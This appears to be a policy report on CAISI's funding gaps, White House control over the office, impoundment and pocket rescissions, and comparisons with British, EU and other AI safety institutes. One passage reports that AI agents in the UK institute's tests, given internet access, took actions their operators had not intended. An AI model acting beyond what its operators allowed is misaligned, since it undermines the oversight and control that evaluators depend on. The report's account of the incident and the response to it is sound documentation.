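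The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, published in November, described the funding levels and the conditions attached to them as unsettled while negotiations continued. The outgoing Congress could finish the regular bills in December and choose a figure for CAISI, or pass another stopgap and leave the decision to its successor. If Congress continued the 2026 levels for the whole year, CAISI would probably have $10 million for a fourth year.

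Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Any bill not enacted by then lapses, including H.R. 9363, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it and repeat the committee stage. The unanimous committee vote suggests they could do this fairly quickly.

The change of control may give CAISI's supporters on the committees more power, because the senior minority member usually becomes chair when the majority changes. Lofgren, who supported the $100 million amendment, is the senior Democrat on the House committee that writes NIST's authorizations. Her Senate counterpart, Maria Cantwell, released principles for regulating AI in October that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). CAISI's supporters will still need the appropriators to agree and the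 President to sign.

### Who controlled the office in 2026

Through most of 2026, politicians in both parties proposed more money for CAISI while the administration tightened its control over the office. The table shows both sequences of events.

| 2026 | Money | Control |
|---|---|---|
| April | The President requests $27 million | The White House removes the new director, Collin Burns, after four days |
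| May | A House committee approves up to $15 million | The Commerce Department takes details of testing agreements off its website |
| June | Another House committee approves an authorization of $20 million a year | The administration stops CAISI from publishing its assessments of models |
| July | The President's science adviser supports more resources | The next director, Chris Fall, resigns after three months |
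| November | The Senate committee publishes its bill | Staff are reporting to the White House |

Burns had been a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company. The department did not explain why the agreements covering testing with xAI, Google and Microsoft disappeared from the website. When Fall left, NIST director Arvind Raman also became acting head of CAISI (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described an office that still had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and was reporting to the White House.

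Lack of money can't explain these events, since removing a director and withholding a finished report cost almost nothing. NIST planned to publish four evaluations in 2027 even if Congress refused the increase, so the existing budget was enough for some publication. If the ban continued, a $27 million appropriation would produce no published reports, even though $5 million of it would be for research and publishing such evaluations.

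The administration is also unlikely to have simply wanted a weak office. The President asked Congress to more than double CAISI's budget in the same month that the White House removed Burns. On 22 July, the day after Bennet reported Fall's resignation, Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told the House Science Committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". The administration plausibly valued CAISI's technical work and wanted to decide who led it and who saw the results. An agency's budget can therefore grow while the agency loses its independence, and someone who looked only at budget figures would mistake this for success.

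CAISI also had little say in the year's main decisions about AI models. According to Transformer, the office was only marginally involved when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT 5.6. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the company had to take it offline, but the results apparently had little effect. Senior White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders argued over the outcome among themselves. A better-funded CAISI might have tested the model more thoroughly, but no one would have had to act on the results.

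The office may yet gain influence. Transformer reported that CAISI was expected to have a "crucial" part in the voluntary testing standards the White House was preparing. The White House finalized those standards in August but had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not check what part, if any, CAISI had.

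A lack of money explains some of the office's weakness. Kratsios told the committee that the government struggles to recruit people who can test AI models because they can earn much more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to bring in talented people for temporary "tours of duty", which he said requires resources. The proposed salaries of roughly $144,000 to $169,000 for scientists would not close that pay gap, though a larger staff could test more models, more often. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for their newest models list several flaws that Britain's much larger institute found and none that CAISI found. Differences in staff and computing probably explain some of this, but CAISI may also have found flaws that never appeared in a public document.

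According to NIST's accounts, it had $51.0 million for AI in fiscal 2025 and committed $38.2 million, leaving about a quarter uncommitted at the end of the year. These figures cover NIST's whole AI budget line, so CAISI may have used its full share. But something other than the size of the appropriation limited NIST's AI work that year, perhaps difficulty hiring. NIST filled the equivalent of 67 full-time jobs out of 81 positions.

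A statute would have prevented some of these events only if it had included specific provisions, such as a requirement that CAISI publish its assessments, with exceptions for security, or limits on the grounds for dismissing its director. A law that only created the office and authorized $20 million would have left decisions about publication and dismissal to the administration. Codifying CAISI would still make it harder to abolish, the benefit Transformer emphasizes, and might help it hire people who want stable jobs.

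CAISI's history shows that an office can receive money without an authorization, and that steady funding doesn't necessarily protect its leadership or its right to publish. A single case can't show how often either happens. It also can't separate the effect of having no statute from the effect of this administration, because CAISI had no statute under President Biden either and published its work then.

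That earlier period suggests that the choices of the people in charge mattered more in 2026 than the size of the budget, which had barely changed. Increasing CAISI's funding before authorizing it by statute would provide a better test. If the office then hired the staff in NIST's plan but its assessments stayed unpublished, the main remaining obstacle would be the administration's control over publication.

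## Money that was appropriated but delayed or withheld

After Congress appropriates money, the agency still has to commit (or "obligate") it, and the President has several ways to slow or stop that. This can leave an obligation gap, which is the amount appropriated minus the amount obligated by a given date. If Congress authorizes $20 million for an office and appropriates $10 million, and the office obligates $7 million by 30 September, the funding gap is $10 million and the obligation gap is $3 million. At the end of fiscal 2025, NIST's AI programs had an obligation gap of $12.8 million, more than CAISI's yearly budget.

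An obligation gap can be harmless, since some appropriations last two years and an agency may need time to choose good projects. It becomes a loss when the money expires, or when an office can't hire because the money came too late.

### How the White House releases money

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, must apportion an appropriation before an agency can use it. This usually means dividing the money by time period or purpose so that the agency doesn't spend too much too early. Officials who break the terms of an apportionment can face administrative or criminal penalties under the Antideficiency Act.

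OMB has 30 days to apportion money after an appropriations act passes. The advocacy group Protect Democracy's *Apportionment Abuses Scorecard* (2026) counts 164 appropriations for fiscal 2026 that OMB released late. It also counts 167 apportionments that put money on an "unallocated" line, where the agency can't spend it. OMB held $1.9 billion for disaster response that way until June 2026. Another 219 apportionments used footnotes to enforce policies such as executive orders, and a court recently struck down one of those footnotes. These counts don't measure how much money OMB held back in total.

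OMB can also ask an agency for a spending plan that explains how it will use its money. In 2025 OMB began writing some of these plans into apportionments, which allowed it to attach further conditions. According to POGO's *Executive Overreach Could Shut Down the Government*, documents from a lawsuit show that agencies had to demonstrate how they were following the administration's priorities before they received funding.

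NIST's spending plan for fiscal 2026 was still under executive branch review on 27 March 2026, according to slides by Gates and Szakal. The President had signed the appropriation 63 days earlier, and the fiscal year was almost half over. NIST intended to protect its work on emerging technologies and cybersecurity and spread the cut in its laboratory budget across other areas. The slides don't show whether NIST could already spend some of the money, so the review may have delayed its work only slightly.

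A long review would do more harm to a new office. The hypothetical Office of Model Testing received $10 million on 1 February and hired five people a month, reaching 40 by the end of September. If OMB had held the money until the end of April, the office would have had only 25 people by the end of September, and its payroll for the year would have been $1.6 million instead of $3.75 million. The director would have had five months to commit the other $8.4 million to contracts or lose whatever was left.

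Agencies sometimes recover from a delay. OMB held back education research money for months in 2026, but the Institute of Education Sciences finished spending more than $170 million by the 30 September deadline (Lieberman, 2026, *Ed. Dept. Meets Research Spending Deadline*). A lawsuit may have helped, since a judge was monitoring the institute's progress.

### Deferrals, rescissions and layoffs

Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974, after President Nixon refused to spend money it had appropriated. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* explains the two kinds of withholding the act allows, both of which require a special message to Congress.

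In a deferral, the President delays spending. He may do this to prepare for contingencies, to save money through greater efficiency or changed requirements, or because another law allows it. Disagreeing with the program isn't a valid reason, and a deferral can't continue past the end of the fiscal year.

In a rescission, the President asks Congress to cancel money, and a policy disagreement is reason enough. He can withhold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session, but must release it if Congress doesn't pass a rescission bill in that time. In May 2025 President Trump proposed canceling $9.4 billion, and Congress largely agreed that July. This was the first successful use of the procedure since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025).

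GAO doesn't treat every delay as illegal. Of the ten recent decisions it lists, four found a violation, four found none and two were mixed. GAO found that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had illegally withheld grant money, but it found no violation when the Interior Department paused a water recycling program.

Layoffs also leave money unspent. In July 2025, GAO decided that mass layoffs at three oversight offices in the Homeland Security Department did not break the act, although agencies can't simply keep the savings (Government Executive, 2025). The Commerce Department could therefore probably shrink CAISI without violating the act, as long as it spent the savings on something else the appropriation allows.

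NIST's vacant AI positions in fiscal 2025 may include jobs it had never filled, so they don't directly measure staff losses. In 2020, GAO considered whether slow hiring at the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, counted as illegally withholding funds.

### Letting money expire

In a pocket rescission, the President sends a rescission message so late that the money expires before the 45 days are over. For money that expires on 30 September, a message on 1 June would leave the agency about eleven weeks to spend it if Congress did nothing. The 45 days after a message on 28 August would run until 12 October, after the money had expired.

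The legal dispute is over a sentence in the act that requires money to "be made available for obligation" unless Congress cancels it within 45 days. The Congressional Research Service describes three readings of that sentence.

| Who | May the President withhold money after sending the message? | What if the money is about to expire? |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | Yes, for up to 45 days | He must release it early enough for the agency to spend it prudently |
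| OMB | Yes, for the full 45 days | He may keep withholding it until it expires |
| A federal district court, September 2025 | No, unless Congress votes to cancel the money | The question doesn't arise |

OMB's best argument is that the act expressly bars deferrals from running into the next fiscal year but includes no such bar for rescissions, which suggests that Congress left it out on purpose. GAO answers that an agency can't use expired money, so letting money expire breaks the duty to make it available. GAO also thinks OMB's reading would let the President repeal part of a law without Congress, much as the Line Item Veto Act did before the Supreme Court struck it down.

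GAO's reading fits the sentence better, because under OMB's reading the requirement to release the money would have no effect in the last weeks of a fiscal year. The district court's reading is harder to defend, since presidents of both parties have withheld money after sending these messages.

President Trump used a pocket rescission in August 2025 to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. A district court ordered the administration to spend the money, but the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding it while the case went on. The Supreme Court was receptive to the argument that private groups can't sue to enforce spending laws, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*. No court has upheld a pocket rescission on the merits.

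The administration used the tactic again on 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended. The center puts the sum at roughly $800 million from 11 accounts, while CBS News' *Trump cancels nearly $1 billion in spending approved by Congress* (2026) gives a higher figure. The CBS article also reports that some lawmakers in both parties called the tactic illegal. Opponents have challenged it in court.

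The head of GAO can sue to force the release of money, but only after a 25-day waiting period. If the President asks Congress to cancel funding five days before it expires, a tactic called a pocket rescission, GAO can't sue in time. If the courts also decide that private groups have no right to sue, nobody may be able to stop the rescission before the money expires.

### Emergency money that a President can refuse

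Congress sometimes labels money as emergency spending, which keeps it outside the usual budget limits, but an agency can use it only if the President agrees with the label. For fiscal 2025 Congress applied the label to all $234 million in NSF's account for building large research facilities. In March 2025 the President left that money out of the emergency spending he approved, so NSF couldn't use it. According to the Congressional Research Service, he said the spending was not truly for emergency needs.

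The President had a point, since research facilities are seldom emergencies and Congress probably used the emergency label to fit more spending under its own limits. His refusal also has a firmer legal basis than a pocket rescission, because the condition was part of the law. But it is uncertain whether a President can accept some of an act's emergency items and reject others, which looks a lot like a line-item veto.

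The refusal reduced NSF's usable appropriation for 2025 from $9,060 million to $8,826 million. An AI office funded with emergency money would face the same risk with each appropriation.

### The slowdown at NSF

NSF had nearly all of its regular appropriation in fiscal 2026 but made far fewer awards than usual, according to figures from Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal research grants, reported in AIP's *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026).

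| Fiscal year | Awards | Research money obligated |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,937 | not given |
| 2025 | 8,647 | $8.3 billion |
| 2026 | 6,218 | $6.4 billion |

The number of NSF awards fell by 43 percent in two years. Quinn (2026) reported in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that NSF had made about 6,200 awards by mid-September, so it made very few in the last two weeks of the fiscal year.

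Part of the fall in the number of awards comes from a change in how NSF pays for grants. Suppose a new program has $4 million a year, and each grant costs $250,000 a year for four years. If NSF pays year by year, the program can start 16 grants in its first year. If it pays each grant in full at the start, it can fund only four. The effect should fade as NSF finishes paying for its older grants. But the change can't explain the 23 percent fall in the money NSF obligated.

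That drop seems to have been mostly a choice. NSF put about $1 billion of its budget into a central account that its core programs couldn't use, according to *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (Wen, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Nature* report. An NSF employee said most of it was for Grand Research Challenges, a new initiative in fields such as AI and advanced materials. NSF's spokesperson told the *New York Times* that the agency had carried money over to invest in priorities that match the administration's.

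NSF can still spend the money because its research appropriation lasts two years. If the initiative goes ahead, AI research could gain from the delay while other fields lose. But any unspent 2026 money will expire on 30 September 2027, and the President could try another pocket rescission that summer.

### Who should control the pace of spending

The administration argues that a President should be able to stop spending he considers wasteful or contrary to his policies. The White House defended the 2025 pocket rescission as a cut to "woke, weaponized, and wasteful" spending, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump attempts pocket rescission to cut $4.9 billion in foreign aid*. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told a House committee that NSF must be "more deliberative" about what it funds (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific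 research*). When members asked about nearly $1 billion in delayed grants, he said he wasn't aware of the details.

The need for deliberation is a reasonable argument for some delay, because Congress provides lump sums partly so that agencies can choose among projects, and an agency that hurries to meet a deadline may choose badly. But it can't justify a pocket rescission, which prevents the agency from choosing any project.

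The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities argues that the President must spend appropriated money on its lawful purposes unless Congress changes the law. GAO takes the same view of pocket rescissions. The center also rejects the administration's claim that the act sets up a dialogue between the branches, because the House had already left Washington when the 2026 message arrived.

Courts have settled few of these questions. Appropriations law gives the executive branch broad powers and is often exempt from judicial review, according to *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026). Cases can also end before a final ruling. In August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted a block on OMB's freeze of grants and loans because OMB had already withdrawn the memo ordering it (Law360, *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*).

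### Protective clauses in the Senate bills

The Senate's draft bills for fiscal 2027 are meant to limit the administration's discretion. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group, they include new or stronger requirements for agencies to report their spending plans. The Senate committee would also reject the administration's plan to close NSF's social science directorate and would require NSF to announce funding opportunities on time. The House version has few such protections.

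Neither chamber has agreed to the Senate language. *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026) is a committee draft, and much of the protective language is in the accompanying statement, which isn't binding by itself. The bill does include a clause on the timely distribution of law enforcement grants. A similar clause for NIST would be stronger than a paragraph in the statement.

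Congress has already tried to limit cuts within NSF by saying that no directorate should fall more than 5 percent below its 2024 level. According to Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, all six of the older research directorates fell by more than that. Together they lost 16 percent, and social science lost 40 percent.

NIH is a more encouraging case. AIP reports that, after a slow start, it spent its entire 2026 budget for outside research, around $34 billion. Noam Ross, a co-founder of Grant Witness, credits the restraints that Congress wrote into appropriations bills. It probably also helped that most of NIH's money expires after one year.

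The appropriations act would protect CAISI best if it replaced the present "up to" wording with a minimum and set a deadline for releasing the money.

### What obligation data can show

If NIST gave CAISI less than its maximum and spent the rest on other laboratory work, the account's obligation gap could be zero, and the data would not show that CAISI had lost money. Obligation figures are useful only when they are broken down to the level being studied, such as a single office. They also count commitments rather than results, and an agency can cancel a grant after recording the money as obligated.

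Early totals can differ widely. Days after fiscal 2026 ended, AIP reported only that NSF had more than $1 billion left. The New York Times reported $1.4 billion, and an OMB document from August had estimated $1.7 billion. These figures range from 11 to 19 percent of NSF's appropriation for the year.

Figures for a small program take longer to appear. NIST published its 2025 obligations for AI in its budget request of April 2026, six months after that fiscal year ended. If it keeps to this schedule, the 2026 figures will appear in spring 2027, halfway through the 2027 fiscal year, and will cover all of NIST's AI work rather than CAISI alone. A congressional committee that wants to know sooner whether CAISI received its money would have to ask NIST directly.

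## Government AI safety institutes compared across countries

The American funding gap is the difference between the sum one law authorizes and the sum another appropriates. Most other countries with AI safety institutes don't authorize a sum in advance, so they have no such gap. In a parliamentary system, the ministers who propose a law also draw up the budget, and they normally command the majority that passes both. They have little reason to promise an office £20 million in one bill and provide half of it in another, because voters would blame them for the shortfall. In Britain, only a minister can propose new public spending in the House of Commons, so a backbench MP could not have offered an amendment like Representative Obernolte's to authorize $100 million a year for CAISI. Ministers can also set up a body inside a department by announcement, without a statute, and pay for it from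 the department's budget.

Shortfalls can still happen in such a system, but they are harder to see. The UK Parliament votes on broad totals for each department. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the UK AI Security Institute until July 2026, sought £15.2 billion in capital funding, the category that includes research, for the year that began on 1 April 2026. Its memorandum explaining the request (DSIT, 2026) doesn't list the institute separately and puts AI spending under a heading for digital, broadcasting and media, together with broadband and the media regulator Ofcom. So MPs had no separate vote on the institute's budget.

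The UK Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at a time in spending reviews. The 2025 review covered research money up to March 2030, so the UK institute's managers had a figure for each of the next four years, while CAISI's managers can't plan with confidence beyond the current stopgap funding. But DSIT (2025) warned that the figures in its table of research budgets "should be treated as a guide" and that it would move money between years and programs. A minister could cut the institute's share partway through a year, much as NIST could spend less than an "up to" clause allows.

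### What governments announced

The table lists six institutes. The sums for Canada and Singapore were announced at or before each institute's launch, and later budgets may have changed them.

| Institute | Set up | Legal basis | Money announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | No statute; in the Prime Minister's own department since July 2026 | £240 million over four years (£60 million a year), then £120 million more in October 2026 |
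| European AI Office | Early 2024 | A decision of the European Commission; duties under the EU's AI Act | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | No statute; set up by the federal government | C$50 million over five years (C$10 million a year) |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | No statute; inside a public agency for information technology | Part of the host agency's budget |
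| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Inside a state research institute; a general AI law now provides for it | Part of the host institute's budget |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | No statute; the government gave the role to an existing university center | S$50 million for the host center, announced in 2022 |

Four of the six institutes have no basis in statute. South Korea's institute opened about 14 months before the country's AI law took effect, and CAISI's supporters in Congress hope that a law will likewise follow CAISI's creation.

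The announced totals cover different periods, so yearly rates are a better comparison. The totals may also fund different things. Singapore's S$50 million went to a research center that already existed when it took on the role of safety institute. Singapore has also committed more than S$1 billion to public AI research from 2025 to 2030. The digital ministry said in answer to a parliamentary question that this money is for fundamental research, applied research and training (MDDI, 2026). Counting it as safety funding would make the institute's funding look twenty times larger than it is.

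Australia, which isn't in the table, has a newer institute. In June 2026 the news agency AAP reported that it had a smaller budget than its foreign counterparts. The responsible minister, Tim Ayres, replied that it had received "substantial investment" and was recruiting more staff. David Pocock, an independent senator, thought the government was out of step with the public's concerns about AI. The dispute resembles the American one over CAISI. Neither side in Australia had an authorized sum to cite.

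A government's published plans also don't show what an institute spent. DSIT's accounts for 2025–26 divide £15.5 billion of spending among its main budget lines and public bodies, but don't list the institute separately. The National Audit Office (2025), Britain's public spending watchdog, found that DSIT spent £735.5 million less than Parliament approved for 2024–25. That underspend is about eleven times the institute's yearly budget, but the department's totals don't show whether the institute spent its whole share.

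### Britain's institute has money but no statute

The UK's AI Safety Institute grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak announced the institute that November at an international summit at Bletchley Park. Ministers have made every major change to it since then by announcement. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to Parliament about its new name, the AI Security Institute.

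In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the Lords, expected the reorganization to take twelve months, which he called "three generations of frontier AI models". The government answered that a new AI minister attending cabinet would keep the work going. Burnham did not need to amend any law to move the institute, and he could have closed it without breaking one.

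Ministers have had several chances to propose a statute for the AI Security Institute. In July 2025 an MP asked whether it would get statutory powers. The reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), was that existing regulators should supervise most AI systems where people use them. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Two years later, Ritchie was still urging the government to deliver them in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. In October 2026 the government said it would consider using a cybersecurity bill to strengthen protections against AI risks for services such as hospitals and utilities, but the announcement did not mention a founding law for the institute.

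The institute's budget is smaller than some announcements suggested. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that the institute would receive £240 million, which sounds like a large expansion. DSIT's table shows the yearly figures.

| Year from 1 April | Planned budget |
|---|---|
| 2025–26 | £66 million |
| 2026–27 | £60 million |
| 2027–28 | £60 million |
| 2028–29 | £60 million |
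| 2029–30 | £60 million |

The £240 million provided £60 million a year for four years, 9 percent less than the previous year's rate. If prices rose 2 percent a year, the £60 million for 2029–30 would be worth about £56.5 million in 2026–27 prices. According to a footnote to the table, the money was meant "to maintain current operations". MPs never voted specifically to reduce the institute's funding, and nobody could measure the cut as a shortfall because the law had never specified a larger sum.

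The government then changed course and announced another £120 million for the institute on 24 October, a few days before the Budget (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The line promising the money doesn't say how many years it covers. If the Treasury spread it over the three budget years from April 2027, it would add £40 million a year and bring the institute's total to £100 million a year. Over six years, it would add only £20 million a year.

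The same announcement included £165 million for biological security, of which £100 million would create an AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic would give that lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Neither the money nor the credits would go to the AI Security Institute, so a total for "AI security" that included them would overstate the institute's resources several times over. The credits are hard to value in money, like the donated computing in the American research pilot.

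### The European AI Office has duties and fewer people than it planned

The European Union has gone furthest in giving its AI body legal powers. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, created the AI Office in early 2024 inside its department for digital policy. The AI Act, adopted later that year, made the Commission the supervisor of general-purpose AI models, the kind that power chatbots and agents. The Commission does this work through the AI Office.

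The EU AI Office can demand technical documents from companies that build general-purpose AI models and can test the models itself. It receives reports of serious incidents involving the most powerful models. It also writes guidance, supports a board of national regulators, and helped outside experts write a code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the EU AI Act. The act as adopted allowed the Commission to fine model companies from August 2026, by up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

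The European Commission first planned for 140 staff in its AI Office, and in 2025 it reported more than 125. They work in five units, only one of which deals mainly with the safety of advanced models. Others support research on AI and robotics or encourage organizations to adopt AI. The total therefore isn't comparable to the British institute's roughly 100 technical staff, most of whom presumably test models or study their risks.

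The distinction matters because the office could have very few people to supervise each company. If 40 of its 125 staff supervised model companies and the act covered 20 companies, two people would have to read each company's documents, test its models and build any legal case against it, while the companies employ thousands. The 40 and 20 are invented, but the number of staff per company would be small under any plausible split.

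As in the United States, EU legislators can give an office duties in one year and leave its staffing to later decisions. The Commission proposes both the laws and the yearly budget, but the European Parliament and the governments of the member states amend and approve them in separate procedures. The Commission attaches an estimate of cost and staff to a proposed law, but the estimate isn't binding when the budget is decided. Understaffing has a different effect in the EU because the AI Office enforces rules that bind companies. If it has too few staff, parts of the law go unenforced, whereas an understaffed testing office in Washington or London runs fewer tests.

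In a 2026 speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the British AI minister Kanishka Narayan recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect child workers achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. Britain now has an expert institution for AI but has not yet passed a law, while the EU is still building the institution to go with the law it has passed.

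### What the money bought

Transformer reported in July 2026 that the British institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratio is consistent with £66 million (about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound) for the British institute and the roughly $15 million that Transformer counts for CAISI, a third of it from a loan.

The ratio of British to American funding depends on the year and on which funds are counted. Britain's £66 million is nearly nine times the $10 million appropriation alone. The ratio would fall to about three if Congress gave CAISI the $27 million that the President requested and Britain kept to its planned £60 million. The Washington think tank IFP has calculated that the difference is much wider relative to each government's total budget.

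If both of Transformer's ratios are right, Britain's AI Security Institute has nearly twice as much money per employee. Some of that money pays for computing and outside research. The institute also lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing among the resources it has beyond its yearly budget, so comparing budgets alone understates its advantage.

Computing budgets matter because tests run on small ones can mislead. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarizes a briefing in which the institute argued that any estimate of a model's hacking ability depends on the computing budget used in the test. A model may exhaust a small budget partway through a long attack that it could complete with a larger one, and the tester would then report it as safer than it is. This conclusion supports the institute's case for more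 funding, but the reasoning is sound.

In its latest annual report, DSIT (2026) credited Britain's institute with testing more than 30 advanced models, publishing a report on trends in AI and building Inspect, free software that other evaluators use. If the 30 tests cover the institute's whole existence up to March 2026, it tested about 12 models a year. Under NIST's plan, CAISI would publish 12 reports a year from 2029, on about a third of the British institute's budget.

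CAISI's apparent advantage in that comparison is uncertain because the two counts measure different things. NIST forecast the number of published reports, while the British figure includes all tests, published or not. Tests also range from a quick run of standard questions to weeks of work on one model. The British institute spends part of its money on research into making AI systems controllable, which wouldn't appear in a count of tests.

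Published findings are better evidence of what the money bought. In May 2026 the institute reported that the length of hacking tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, according to Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a statement to Parliament. Its April evaluation, which showed that Anthropic's Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses, drew interest from other governments (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes the technology secretary on this).

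Companies' safety documents provide a third measure. As the CAISI section noted, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several flaws in their newest models and CAISI with none. These counts are hard to compare because companies can group flaws differently. A study by the British institute found tens of thousands of vulnerabilities in AI agents, according to a minister's answer of June 2026 in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A company might list three of them, or describe them all as one weakness. The two institutes also have an agreement to share research and testing, so a finding credited to one could rest partly on the other's work.

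The institute made a serious mistake despite its large budget. Over the summer of 2026, its AI agents took actions in tests that their operators had not intended, as did agents at several other organizations. Narayan told Parliament that the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, and that standard security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. The institute stopped the work, investigated and published its findings. It is now adding real-time monitoring and stronger barriers around its tests, which will use some of its budget without increasing its number of evaluations.

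### Whether money bought the influence

Transformer found that the British institute also had more influence inside government than CAISI, with links to regulators and to the National Cyber Security Centre. It had six times the money, but the two institutes differ in other ways too, and with only two cases, comparing their total funding can't show how much of the influence came from money. Changes within each country are more informative.

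Government AI safety institutes differ in their access to models. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the UK institute was one of only "a handful" of organizations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute has no legal power to demand such access. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. By 12 October the institute was evaluating the newest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

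The institute's planned budget stayed the same throughout those weeks, but companies, and perhaps the American government, changed how willing they were to let it see the models. Money may still help indirectly, because a company has more reason to share a model with testers who find flaws it missed. The European AI Office can rely on the law for access to models that companies offer in the EU, though the law doesn't guarantee access before release.

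Pay rules and hiring also matter. The British institute describes itself as a startup inside government, and its chief technology officer and chief scientist both came from senior jobs at AI companies. NIST left about a quarter of its AI money uncommitted in fiscal 2025 and had unfilled positions, so a larger appropriation might not have increased its staff right away. Staff quality is probably not the main difference between the two countries' institutes. Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions.

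The British institute is also much closer to decision-makers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Since July it has been part of the Prime Minister's department. When it finds something alarming, one of its leaders can tell the Prime Minister directly. CAISI's staff also report to the White House, but in 2026 the White House tightened its control over them and gave them little say in decisions.

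The UK institute's closeness to government has drawbacks for those outside it. In a September 2026 letter published by UK Parliament, a House of Commons committee studying AI and the workforce complained that the institute had left its request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when MPs would be away for their party conferences. The committee said this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament. Without a statute, the institute has no legal duty of its own to report to MPs. It publishes its research because ministers allow it to, and a prime minister could stop that by doing what the American administration did to CAISI in June.

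Influence within government is also limited when no one has the power to act on a finding. In May 2026 an MP pointed out that the institute's pre-release analysis had not stopped xAI's chatbot Grok from producing sexualized images (Westminster Brief). More money for testing would not have changed this, because the institute could not order xAI to do anything.

The timing of the British institute's budget changes is the best evidence against a simple link from money to influence. In April 2026 its yearly budget fell from £66 million to £60 million. Three months later the institute moved to the Prime Minister's department, and a minister for AI began attending cabinet. The extra £120 million came in October. The summer's incidents and the release of more capable models may explain both the move and the money, but the order of events suggests that political standing helped to bring in money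 at least as much as the reverse.

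## Estimates of what adequate funding would cost

CAISI's fiscal 2026 funding was $10 million short if it needed the amount in H.R. 9363, and $90 million short if it needed the amount the bill's sponsor prefers.

### Three yardsticks

Authorized sums are easy to find, but legislators choose them partly to get bills passed. Representative Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill insufficient, and NSF's authorized sums came mostly from plans to double its budget. Neither was based on a list of duties and their cost.

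NIST's staff know the work, but others revise their budget request before Congress sees it. Gates and Szakal describe two rounds of review, in which the Commerce Department and then the White House align the request with their priorities. NIST's staff may have wanted much more than $27 million for CAISI, and the published request wouldn't show it.

Budget requests also change with the President. The fiscal 2025 budget proposed $65 million for the Commerce Department's AI work, mainly to carry out President Biden's executive order, according to IAPS's *AI Highlights from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*. NIST's part was an increase of $47.7 million, and Robusto's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* urged Congress to provide all of it. In May 2025, four months after President Trump revoked the order, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and 23 other organizations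 still asked for $47.7 million because NIST hadn't yet published a newer request.

The remaining method is to list an office's tasks, estimate the people and equipment each one needs, and add up the costs. The Institute for Progress (IFP) did this for CAISI in 2026.

### How the Institute for Progress reached $84 million

IFP took most of its task list for CAISI from the White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. The plan has more than 90 recommendations, and NIST (2026) counts over 25 that name NIST directly. IFP added the duties that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced when he renamed the office CAISI, then estimated the cost of two versions. A "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million a year and could run basic tests and write baseline standards. An "equipped" one would cost $84 million a year and could carry out every task on the list.

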